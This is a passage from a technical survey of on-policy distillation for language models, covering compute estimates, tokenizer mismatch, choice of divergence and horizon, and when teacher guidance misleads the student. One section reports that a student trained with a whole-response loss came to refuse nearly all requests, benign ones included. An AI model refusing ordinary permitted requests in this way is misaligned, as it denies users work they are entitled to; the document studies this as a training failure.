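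In October 2025, Thinking Machines published a replication on a smaller budget. The team fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 prompts with solutions from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and reached 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The post names Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but a note says the team used the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Student and teacher therefore came from the same base model, so the gap between them may have been unusually easy to close. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger teacher can fail where a weaker one succeeds.

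Thinking Machines estimated that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than getting the same improvement from more SFT. The team extrapolated the SFT figure instead of running the extra training. The score had risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending that trend gave a score of 70% at about 2 million prompts. The team calls this optimistic for SFT, because progress could stall before then.

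The estimate counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training the student with the extra SFT would take 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. On-policy distillation took 1.66 × 10²⁰ for student and teacher together, even when the scoring is counted as if the 32-billion-parameter model did it, which gives the factor of 9. If the developer also had to generate the extra solutions with a large model, which would take another 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, the factor would be about 30.

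Both factors exclude training on the first 400,000 prompts, which the distilled student also depends on. Including that stage for both methods lowers the factors to about 3.4 and 4.4. The higher factors apply to someone who already has the 60% checkpoint, and the lower ones to someone starting from the base model.

### Recovering what earlier training has found

Thinking Machines also compared distillation with reinforcement learning more directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 70 steps. The trained model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model, which reached the teacher's AIME'24 score in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation can also use shorter responses and smaller batches, so Thinking Machines estimates that it needs 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

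This teacher existed only because the team had already run the reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore measures how much computation a student needs to copy a policy once another model has found it. Thinking Machines similarly says that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for strategies that work, while distillation only has to teach the final one, so the student skips the strategies that the teacher tried and abandoned. The saving is useful when one compute-intensive run can serve several students, but distillation can't replace that first run.

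In another version of this experiment, the student trained on a single prompt, a problem about limits. It wrote 256 responses in each of 20 steps, 5,120 in total, and then roughly matched the teacher on AIME'24. Repeated reinforcement learning on one prompt often teaches a model to memorise the answer. Distillation gives no special reward for the answer, and thousands of different attempts at one problem give the teacher many different prefixes to score. The result suggests that the variety of the student's text can matter more than the number of prompts. The student's success may depend on how closely related the two models were, because the teacher differed from the student's starting point only by a short run of training. A teacher would be unlikely to pass on knowledge of subjects unfamiliar to the student through one problem about limits.

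The last experiment used distillation to repair a model. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned the material but got worse at following instructions, as measured by a test called IF-eval. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training reduced this loss, but no proportion prevented it entirely. The team then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

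| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge. The score on the documents rose by five points, although the teacher had never seen them. Perhaps the student could make better use of what it had learned once it was good at answering questions again. The post doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, so the gain could also be partly noise.

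Ordinary SFT on a model's own responses did not offer the same protection. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines trained it on its own samples. The post suggests a possible explanation. Such data should leave the model unchanged on average, but each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model slightly. The remaining text then comes from an earlier version of the model and is off-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by sampling new text at each step and comparing it with a fixed teacher.

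### Access to the teacher's probabilities

The basic algorithm requires one number from the teacher for each token the student generates. Li and colleagues compare it with two versions that require more, one using the whole vocabulary and the other using only the k tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. The full-vocabulary version removes the noise from sampling one token at each position, but it uses far more memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 10,000 tokens requires a billion probabilities from each model. The top-k version loses little in practice, because a small set of tokens usually holds nearly all the probability.

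These versions are simplest to use when the developer can run the teacher and both models use the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. If the student's tokenizer treats "multiply" as one token and the teacher's splits it into "multi" and "ply", the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. Even where both tokenizers split the text the same way, each vocabulary contains tokens that the other lacks.

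Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, tested how much this matters. They split each student response with both tokenizers and marked where the token boundaries coincided. Where exactly one student token and one teacher token covered the same text, they compared the two models' probabilities over the tokens that both vocabularies contain. They gave the other positions no training signal.

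For three pairs of models from different developers, between 85.6% and 97.0% of the student's tokens had such a one-to-one match. The pair whose vocabularies overlapped least had the most matches, because the tokens that differ tend to be rarely used. The table compares average accuracy on mathematics and programming with that of the best of four existing methods for mismatched tokenizers.

| Teacher and student | Before distillation | Best existing method | One-to-one matches only |
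|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.2-3B | 26.96% | 31.59% | 32.86% |
| Granite-4.1-8B to Phi-4-mini | 36.55% | 41.75% | 42.49% |
| Granite-4.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.56% | 46.55% | 47.35% |

The simplest approach came first with all three pairs, though the leads over the existing methods are small. Hou and colleagues also tried using the remaining positions, by training the student to match the teacher's total probability for each mismatched stretch of text. Accuracy fell in all 18 settings they tried, by 0.27 to 1.20 points. They tested only one way of using those positions, so a better one may exist, but the result is a reason not to assume that using more positions helps. Song and Zheng describe another method, which converts the teacher's probabilities, byte by byte, into probabilities for the student's tokens. In one programming experiment, its targets for blank spaces ruined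 the student's indentation until the researchers excluded those positions.

Distillation is harder when the teacher is available only through a service that returns text. The sequence-level distillation method from 2016 still works because it requires only the teacher's responses. The DASD method brings the text closer to the student's own by having the teacher continue prefixes the student wrote. The student then trains on a fixed collection of these continuations, so the prefixes become less representative of its writing as it improves.

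Other methods still train on text newly generated by the student, but replace the missing teacher probabilities with another judgement. GAD trains a separate model on the teacher's responses and turns its judgement of each new student response into a reward. ROPD compares the teacher's and student's responses to produce a list of criteria for each prompt, then rewards the student for meeting them. Both methods score whole responses, so the credit-assignment problem returns. OmniOPD works closer to the token level. It selects passages where the student was uncertain, has the teacher write its own continuations from those points, and scores the student's version by its similarity to them. Its performance relative to distillation with real probabilities depends on the pair of models and the similarity measure.

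## How the choice of loss changes what the student learns

On-policy distillation compares student and teacher at every token. To turn that comparison into a loss, a developer has to choose the divergence (the measure of mismatch), the horizon (how far ahead a token's consequences count) and how many of the teacher's probabilities to use. Experiments often change more than one of these at once. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that reverse KL over whole responses requires text from the student, while forward KL over whole responses requires text from the teacher. Switching between them therefore also changes whose text the student learns from.

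### Mode covering and mode seeking

Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking" because only forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. The difference matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL stretches the student's peak across both, which puts much of the student's probability in the gap between them. Reverse KL places the student's peak on one of the teacher's peaks and leaves the other uncovered.

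Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argue that the teacher would hardly ever write the text in the gap, and that a small student should learn fewer kinds of answer and get them right. Their method, also called MiniLLM, minimises reverse KL. With a 1.3-billion-parameter student and a 13-billion-parameter teacher, it scored 60.7 on an instruction-following test in which GPT-4 rated each response relative to a reference answer, compared with 52.7 for distillation on human-written text with forward KL. But the MiniLLM student also trained largely on its own text, so reverse KL may not account for the whole improvement.

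Agarwal and colleagues trained the student on text it generated itself and varied only the divergence. On news summaries, moving from forward towards reverse KL made the student's output less varied and often better. The differences in quality narrowed at lower sampling temperatures, which concentrate any student's sampling on its most likely tokens. The best divergence depended on the task.

### Gradients that vanish too early

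Mode covering and mode seeking describe where training ends up, but the gradient determines how quickly it gets there. A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. From the derivation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a training step changes the logit of token a in proportion to

forward KL: T(a) − S(a)

reverse KL: S(a) × (log [T(a) / S(a)] + KL(S ‖ T))

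In the worked example of the previous section, the teacher started with "2 × 3" 90% of the time and the student 30%. The push on that token is 0.60 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Now suppose the student starts with "5 + 2" 99% of the time and with "2 × 3" once in 1,000 attempts. The forward push grows to 0.90, but the reverse push shrinks to 0.01, even though the student is now much further from the teacher. The reverse formula multiplies everything else by the student's probability for the token, so a token the student rarely uses gets very little push.

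*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that the whole gradient can vanish in this way. At a given prefix, the size of the forward-KL gradient is exactly twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of tokens, so it reaches zero only when the models agree. The reverse-KL gradient can be arbitrarily small while that distance is close to its maximum of 1, for example when the student is almost certain of a single wrong token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two, has the same problem, but an equally weighted sum of forward and reverse KL does not.

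They also prove that training time differs between the losses for a simplified student whose logits can be adjusted directly. If the student starts with probability p for the right token, forward KL needs a number of steps that grows with log(1/p). Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon need at least (1/p)^a steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent a is 1 for a two-token vocabulary but falls to about 0.08 for 100,000 tokens, so the theorem guarantees little for a realistic language model. The result concerns only training speed. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a vanishing gradient does not give reverse KL a different optimum or make a token impossible to learn.

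The experimental evidence is more convincing. Strauss and colleagues collected 96 APIs (functions and other interfaces) from 14 Python libraries, first released between October 2024 and April 2025. They wrote 480 short programs, each of which included a comment describing its goal and stopped just before the name of one of these APIs. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, came out in September 2024, so its training data could not have included the APIs. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model with extra training on them.

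With forward KL or the equal mixture, the student soon named the right API as often as the teacher. Learning was much slower with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon. These results cover prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of at most 0.001, which is where the theory predicts the largest gap. Every loss used the full vocabulary, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. The measurements come from the training prompts, so they show how fast the student learned the names rather than how well it could use the APIs in new programs.

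Reverse KL did better when the student already had some ability. In another experiment, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters learned from teachers with 4 to 32 billion. The students initially solved 13.0% and 23.3% of a set of mathematics problems, respectively. Reverse KL matched or beat forward KL with every teacher, and its lead grew with the teacher's size. The tokens that gained the most probability under reverse KL were usually already likely under the student, whereas forward KL often promoted unlikely ones. Strauss and colleagues suggest that forward KL made the small students imitate styles of reasoning they couldn't carry through. The weighting that slows the learning of new facts may therefore help a student improve on methods it can already use.

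### A better teacher can lower the reward

A step towards a better teacher does not always improve the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, give an example with three possible responses. The last two columns of the table show how fast each response's probability changes in a small natural-gradient step, an idealised update that measures distance by the change in the model's probabilities, not its weights.

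| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change under reverse KL | Change under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325, compared with the student's 0.275. Both losses lower the probability of the mediocre response, which the student overuses. But reverse KL moves most of that probability to the bad response, because the student already writes that one often and seldom writes the excellent one. As a result, the average reward falls at a rate of 0.19. Forward KL changes each probability in proportion to the gap between teacher and student, so the average reward rises at a rate of 0.05.

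Agrawal and colleagues prove that forward KL always improves the reward in this sense if the teacher is better on average, the step is small, the prefixes stay fixed and the student can represent the change. The counterexample concerns the start of training. A student that can copy this teacher would eventually reach 0.325 under either loss, but one that can't, or that stops training early, might end up worse than it began.

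### Crediting a token with later disagreement

The calculations so far take each prefix as given, but an early token also affects which prefixes come later. Gu and colleagues include this effect by minimising reverse KL over whole responses:

KL = E[Σₜ log [S(yₜ | sₜ) / T(yₜ | sₜ)]]

where E is the average over responses the student writes. The student's weights affect this average in two ways. They change the probabilities inside the logarithm, and they change which responses the student writes. The first effect contributes nothing to the gradient on average, because the probabilities at each prefix always add up to 1. The second makes a response more likely if its total disagreement with the teacher is low, and every token in the response shares that total. A token can't affect disagreement that came before it, however, so those earlier terms average to zero and we can drop them. This leaves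 the general update with the coefficient

cₜ = Aₜ + Aₜ₊₁ + … + Aₙ

where Aₜ is the token's own score from the basic algorithm and n is the length of the response. Local matching keeps only Aₜ.

In the running example, "5 + 2" had a score of −2.48. Suppose "7 × 3" later gets −3, because the teacher would have corrected the mistake by then, and the remaining tokens get about zero. Local matching gives "5 + 2" a coefficient of −2.48, but the whole-response loss adds the later scores and gives it −5.48, which penalizes the original mistake more heavily.

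The drawback is noise, since the coefficient of an early token now depends on everything the student writes afterwards. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the worst-case bound on the variance of the update grows with n⁴, where n is the length of the output, compared with n² for local matching. Real training may be far from the worst case, but in a small simulated task the variance also rose as later scores were given more weight. With the full sum, the policy drifted instead of reaching its target.

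MiniLLM needed several adjustments to work. It calculates the immediate term over the full vocabulary, so only the later terms depend on sampling. Some students learned to repeat phrases because the teacher scored repetition highly, so MiniLLM samples its training text from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher probabilities. Students also wrote responses that were too short, since longer ones tend to accumulate lower totals. MiniLLM therefore divides the later terms by the number of remaining tokens. The result only approximates the gradient above. For example, correcting exactly for the teacher's share in the sampling would require a product of ratios over the whole prefix. That product is too noisy, so MiniLLM uses only the current token's ratio.

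### The future agreement bias

Strauss and colleagues found a problem with the whole-response loss that would remain even without sampling noise. On average, its update at a prefix is the same as local reverse-KL matching to an altered teacher:

T′(a) ∝ T(a) × exp(−D(a))

Here D(a) is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's continuations after token a. The altered teacher favours tokens after which the two models currently agree, even if the real teacher gives those tokens low probability. Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias. Suppose the teacher gives "2 × 3" a probability of 0.90 and "5 + 2" a probability of 0.05, while D is 5 after "2 × 3" and 1 after "5 + 2". The altered teacher then makes "5 + 2" about three times as likely as "2 × 3". The distortion fades as the student learns the continuations, so the student tends to learn late positions first and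 correct the early ones afterwards.

A navigation task shows how harmful this can be. The student starts at the top of a binary tree and has to reach the leftmost leaf by choosing left at every step. The teacher nearly always goes left, but after a first step to the right, it chooses left or right with equal probability. The student initially chooses with equal probability everywhere, so it matches the teacher after a first step to the right but disagrees at every step after a first step to the left. In a tree 15 levels deep, where the teacher errs with probability 0.0001, that later disagreement adds up to about 55. The teacher's preference for going left at the first step is only about 9 on the same scale.

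For trees where the teacher becomes more reliable with depth, Strauss and colleagues prove that a single update moves nearly all the student's probability to the wrong first step. The number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially with the square of the depth. Local matching never lowers the probability of the correct first step, and its training time grows only slightly faster than the depth. As before, the proof assumes that the logits can be adjusted directly. A transformer, the usual network for language models, made the same early mistake on the 15-level tree but recovered after learning the later positions.

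The same bias can affect how a model handles safety. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. With the whole-response loss, the student came to refuse nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. With local matching, its refusal rates moved towards the teacher's on both kinds of request, whichever of the three divergences the team used. The result held over three training runs and also appeared with a pair of Gemma 3 models.

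The likely reason is that refusals are short and formulaic, so once one has begun, the models' predictions differ much less than they can in a helpful answer, which could continue in many ways. The repetition and early stopping that Gu and colleagues had observed are consistent with this explanation, because two models tend to predict similar continuations of a repeated phrase, and a response that has ended has no further tokens on which they could differ. These experiments used the plain whole-response loss, so they don't show whether MiniLLM's adjustments would have prevented the refusals.

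The bias can help when a problem has several solutions and the student can already complete one of them, since favouring that one may be quicker than learning the teacher's preferred method. Strauss and colleagues confirm this in a modified tree and an arithmetic task.

The longer horizon also does better in Agrawal and colleagues' other counterexample. A student makes two choices among a, b and c, and can adjust only how often it picks a. For the first choice, the student initially picks evenly among the three, as the teacher does. After a, the teacher picks b more often than c, which the student can't copy. The reward is 1 if the first choice is b. With local matching, the student keeps picking b a third of the time because the models already agree on the first choice. The whole-response loss includes the unavoidable disagreement after a, so minimising it lowers the probability of a to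 1/5 and raises that of b to 2/5.

The example shows that local matching can miss the consequences of an early choice. But the teacher earns only 1/3, and avoiding future disagreement helped here only because of where the reward was. If the reward had been for a, the same change would have lowered the student's reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, combines a forward loss with credit for later disagreement. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with a local reverse-KL method. The two methods differ in both divergence and horizon, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

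### Discounting as a middle course

A discounted loss counts later disagreement, but less and less with distance:

cₜ = Aₜ + γAₜ₊₁ + γ²Aₜ₊₂ + …

Setting γ to 0 gives local matching, and setting it to 1 gives the whole-response loss. With γ = 0.99, a score 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 tokens later for less than 1%. Describing a method called γOPD, Song and Zheng explain that for any fixed γ below 1, the variance of the coefficient has a bound that does not grow with the length of the response.

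Discounting seems to prevent the worst effects of a full horizon. In the γOPD experiments, training without a discount produced very large gradients, and the student's outputs rapidly lost variety. An intermediate discount worked better. *GR-OPD* (2026) compared γ = 0.99 with γ = 1, which applies no discount. Without the discount, reward eventually declined while responses kept getting longer. With it, reward continued to improve and length grew more slowly.

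It is less clear that discounting improves on local matching. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) tried four discounts between 0.99 and 0.9999 with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and none beat local reverse KL on AIME'24. Discounts of 0.995 and 0.999 made the student lose nearly all variety and perform much worse. The experiment also used a second decay setting, so it doesn't directly test the formula above, but its results are a reason to include local matching as a baseline in any trial of a longer horizon.

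### One token, a few or the whole vocabulary

The basic algorithm compares the models only on the token the student sampled. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, at a fixed prefix, this comparison gives a noisy estimate of the reverse-KL gradient that is correct on average. However, a negative score does not show what the student should have written instead.

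Suppose the student samples "5 + 2" and two teachers each give it a probability of 0.05. One teacher puts the rest of its probability on "2 × 3", and the other puts it on "Let's multiply first". The student would get the same update from both, because the other tokens gain probability in line with the student's own probabilities, not the teachers'.

For the student that starts with "2 × 3" once in 1,000 attempts, about 70% of the average push towards "2 × 3" comes from that one attempt. A run that never samples it loses that part of the signal.

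Using the full vocabulary removes this source of noise but requires the extra memory described in the previous section. Using only the top k tokens requires less memory, but its effect depends on how the loss treats the other tokens.

| Version | Bias at a fixed prefix | Noise from sampling the next token | Teacher probabilities per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | None | High | 1 |
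| Top k, rescaled to add up to 1 | Ignores tokens outside the set | None | k |
| Full vocabulary | None | None | The whole vocabulary |

Rescaling can hide a large mismatch between the student and the teacher. If the student gives the k tokens the same relative probabilities as the teacher but puts half its total probability on other tokens, the rescaled loss is zero. Song and Zheng describe alternatives that put the remaining tokens in a single group or estimate their contribution from samples. Some of these match the full-vocabulary gradient on average. None of the versions removes the noise from sampling the prefixes.

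Fu and colleagues tested a top-k loss that takes its k tokens from the teacher's distribution, so that it includes alternatives to which the student gives little probability. The teacher and student each had about 7 billion parameters. The student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.2 before training to 36.4 with the sampled-token loss and 41.7 with the top-k loss. Much of the gap between the two losses came from special tokens that the teacher and student split differently. With these tokens excluded, the scores were 40.7 for sampled tokens and 41.5 for top k. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the remaining 0.8-point difference is too small to establish an advantage.

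Subtracting a baseline from each token's score can reduce the noise of the sampled-token version without changing its average update. *KL for a KL* (2026) uses the average score at each prefix as the baseline. In the original worked example that average was −1.23, so the score of "5 + 2" changes from −2.48 to −1.25 and that of "2 × 3" from +1.10 to +2.33. The developer has to calculate the average over the full vocabulary or estimate it from the top k tokens. The average update is still that of reverse KL, so it pushes only weakly on tokens the student seldom uses.

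### Matching the loss to the task

When a student has to learn facts or names it would rarely produce, forward KL or an equal mixture works better, with either the full vocabulary or the teacher's top tokens. Reverse KL was slow in the API test even with the full vocabulary, so seeing the teacher's preferred token isn't enough. Forward KL also suits a teacher that returns only text, whereas reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the gradient of forward KL by asking the teacher for the next token after the student's prefix, much as DAgger does.

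Reverse KL is a reasonable default for a student that can already solve some of the problems, particularly if the teacher is much larger. The sampled-token version may be good enough when memory is limited. Forward KL is worth reconsidering if the application needs varied answers or if reinforcement learning will follow, since Song and Zheng report that further training can reverse the ranking of the divergences.

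Local matching is the safer choice when the student could fall back on a short stock response, such as a refusal or "I don't know". A discounted loss is worth trying when early choices matter and the student can complete some approaches much better than others, as long as the developer monitors response length and variety. Strauss and colleagues offer such rules of thumb, but there is still no reliable way to calculate the best loss from measurements of the student, teacher and task.

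## When the expert's advice is wrong on the student's text

Every loss in the previous section moves the student towards the teacher's next-token probabilities, even when those probabilities favour a wrong answer. On-policy training uses prefixes the student wrote, which are familiar to the student but can be unfamiliar to the teacher. A teacher that solves 5 + 2 × 3 on its own starts with "2 × 3", so it has had little practice in continuing from "5 + 2 = 7". A correction would be useful here, but language models mainly learn to continue a text in the direction it is already going. The teacher may therefore give "7 × 3" a high probability, and the student then learns to finish the wrong answer.

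In one example from Fu and colleagues, a student had begun to repeat itself. The teacher's probabilities for the repeated tokens stayed close to the student's, so training did little to discourage the loop. This is one of three causes they give for brittleness in the sampled-token version of the method. Another is that most sampled tokens get negative scores, so the few positive ones have a large influence on training, even when they are filler words. The third is the tokenizer mismatch described earlier.

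Their top-k loss helped with this brittleness. In a run that alternated mathematics with ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it raised the average mathematics score from 34.8 to 41.7 and the ALFWorld success rate from 90.6% to 95.3%. The loss still treats the teacher's preferences as correct, though.

### The teacher's shrinking lead

A direct test of the teacher is to cut off a student's response partway and have the teacher finish it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Meet Students Where They Are*, using five sets of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B was the teacher for its own base version, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was the teacher for a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

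| Share of the student's response kept | Qwen3-4B teacher's accuracy | DeepSeek 7B teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 46.63% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 40.32% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 37.73% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 36.51% |
| Student working alone | 12.49% | 29.58% |

When the student finishes its own prefixes, it is in effect writing whole responses, so its accuracy doesn't depend on where those prefixes end. The Qwen teacher's lead over its student therefore fell from 48.5 points to 9.9, and the DeepSeek teacher's from 17.1 to 6.9.

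Some of this fall is unavoidable, since a teacher that received the complete response would inherit the student's answer. But much of it was avoidable, because the Qwen teacher's accuracy at the 90% cut rose to 47.68% after Zhang and colleagues gave it extra training on student prefixes. They did not test the teachers on equally long prefixes of their own, so length may explain part of the decline. *O²PD* (2026) offers some evidence that length is not the whole explanation. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter teacher did worse with longer student prefixes, while the student did better with longer teacher prefixes.

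Li and colleagues found a similar decline within student responses longer than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's continuations were right more often than the student's by 37 percentage points after the first 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. The student may already be stuck in many responses this long, so the decline could be gentler in other responses. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum length of training responses, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while training became unstable with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. With the 15,000-token limit, the instability began at the ends of responses and spread to earlier positions, so a shorter limit is an easy precaution.

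These tests let the teacher write long continuations, but distillation uses its preferences one token at a time. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how much shorter interventions help. Replacing one token in a student's response with the teacher's choice, then letting the student continue, raised the success rate from 9.91% to 11.31%. Sixteen teacher tokens raised it by 3.25 points, 128 tokens by 16.51 points, and letting the teacher finish the response by 79.68 points. A single token gave very little of the benefit of letting the teacher finish, but training changes the student at many positions, so small effects can still add up.

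### Whether the guidance points towards success

As with "So" and "Therefore" earlier, the teacher's probabilities alone don't show whether a disagreement affects the answer. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, therefore compared the update from distillation with the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. They calculated a gradient alignment score in five steps:

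1. The student writes 200 responses to a question. Responses that share a prefix and then differ form the branches of a tree.
2. For each likely next token a at a branching point, the researchers estimate P(a), the student's chance of reaching the right answer after that token. If too few responses include the token, the student writes more from there, up to 100 for an important token.
3. The ideal push on the token's logit is S(a) × (P(a) − P̄), where P̄ is the student's average chance of success at that prefix. The part in brackets is the advantage from the first section.
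4. The push from distillation is S(a) × (log [T(a) / S(a)] + KL(S ‖ T)), the reverse-KL gradient from the previous section.
5. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of pushes. It is +1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

We can apply this to the earlier example by supposing that the student reaches the right answer 10% of the time after "5 + 2", 90% of the time after "2 × 3" and 50% of the time after anything else.

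| First calculation | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Chance of success | Ideal push | Distillation push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.17 | −0.75 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.16 | +0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.05 |

The two pushes are nearly proportional, so the score is almost exactly 1. Now suppose the student has written "5 + 2 = 7". It continues with "7 × 3" 80% of the time and always fails, and writes "Wait" 20% of the time and often recovers. If the teacher gives "7 × 3" a probability of 0.95, distillation makes the recovery less likely and the score is −1.

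Armandpour and colleagues applied the score to Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The guidance came from three larger models and from five versions of the student that had seen extra information. On BoolQ, the average score was only about +0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91.

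Some of that spread comes from how the score is calculated. With two candidate tokens, each list of pushes raises one token as much as it lowers the other, so the score has to be +1 or −1. If every branching point had two candidates, an average of +0.03 would mean that the guidance was right 51.5% of the time. But this average weights every choice equally, and the scores were higher when the researchers gave more weight to choices that strongly affected success.

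Guidance was better aligned on responses that ended in a wrong answer. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, average alignment was 0.058 on wrong responses and 0.001 on right ones. The pattern held for both students on both benchmarks, although the unweighted difference for the larger student on MMLU could be due to chance. How much the teacher and student disagreed hardly predicted whether the guidance was useful, with correlations below 0.05.

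Training a student only on problems it fails can lower its accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems that the students currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the KL divergence kept shrinking. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training problems were not concentrated on failures.

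The two findings may be compatible. Armandpour and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same question, so the student could already solve it some of the time. On a problem the student never solves, every next token has about the same, near-zero chance of leading to a right answer. The ideal push is then almost zero, so the teacher's guidance has little to match.

### Why a stronger teacher can give a weaker student

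Researchers often attribute failures of distillation to a capacity gap, meaning that the teacher is too far ahead for the student to learn from it. Li and colleagues compared two teachers for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning. The other was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored slightly higher on mathematics. The student closed more than 80% of the performance gap to the smaller teacher but gained nothing from the larger one. Using the same three models, Zhang and colleagues raised the student's accuracy from 29.58% to 41.97% with the smaller teacher, but only to 30.20% with the larger one.

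Li and colleagues argue that the teacher must reason similarly enough to the student and must have learned something that the student's training did not cover. They do not consider size the real obstacle. They tested this by reversing the roles and making JustRL-1.5B the student. With its own earlier version as the teacher, it lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, it fell to about the same level, although that teacher scored higher than the student did at the start. The two DeepSeek teachers had learned from similar data and seem to have given nearly the same guidance despite their different sizes. A 7-billion-parameter teacher with further reinforcement learning gave the original student much larger gains.

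To compare how the models reason, Li and colleagues looked at each model's 16 most probable tokens at every position in the student's text. The share of tokens on both lists rose from about 72% to 91% in successful runs, while it stagnated in failed ones. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of the probability throughout training, so most of the change must lie in how the student divided its probability among them. Training on the shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on the student's full list, while training on the tokens that weren't shared was much less effective.

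This fits with reverse KL having only a weak effect on tokens the student rarely uses. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) adds that the probability of a more likely token can change much more, sometimes in the opposite direction to the teacher's preference. A teacher therefore has little influence through reverse KL when its good suggestions are tokens the student rarely uses.

The failed teacher's scores still distinguished right responses from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues averaged the scores over each response, a right response outscored a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that succeeded. They suggest that the larger teacher's token scores pull the student in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

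Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, present evidence that the teacher's size affects how often its advice is wrong. They checked the sign of the teacher's score on the final answer in 1,000 responses from Qwen3-1.7B, half of them correct. The sign was wrong for 30.6% of answers with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher, which penalised nearly every answer, right or wrong.

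However, the final answer is a poor place to judge a teacher, because the useful penalty belongs on the step that caused the mistake. Armandpour and colleagues looked at the whole response and found no clear trend with teacher size. For the 0.6-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, teachers with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 0.016 and 0.018. Versions of the student that had seen a correct solution scored 0.041 to 0.047, though the margins of error are wide.

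### How much of the gain depends on the teacher

Ding and Zhang also questioned whether the student needs the teacher's scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and the sampled-token loss, then removed parts of the signal. Training only on responses where the teacher's score on the final answer had the wrong sign worked about as well as training on all responses. Training on only the 20% of tokens the student had given the lowest probability also worked about as well.

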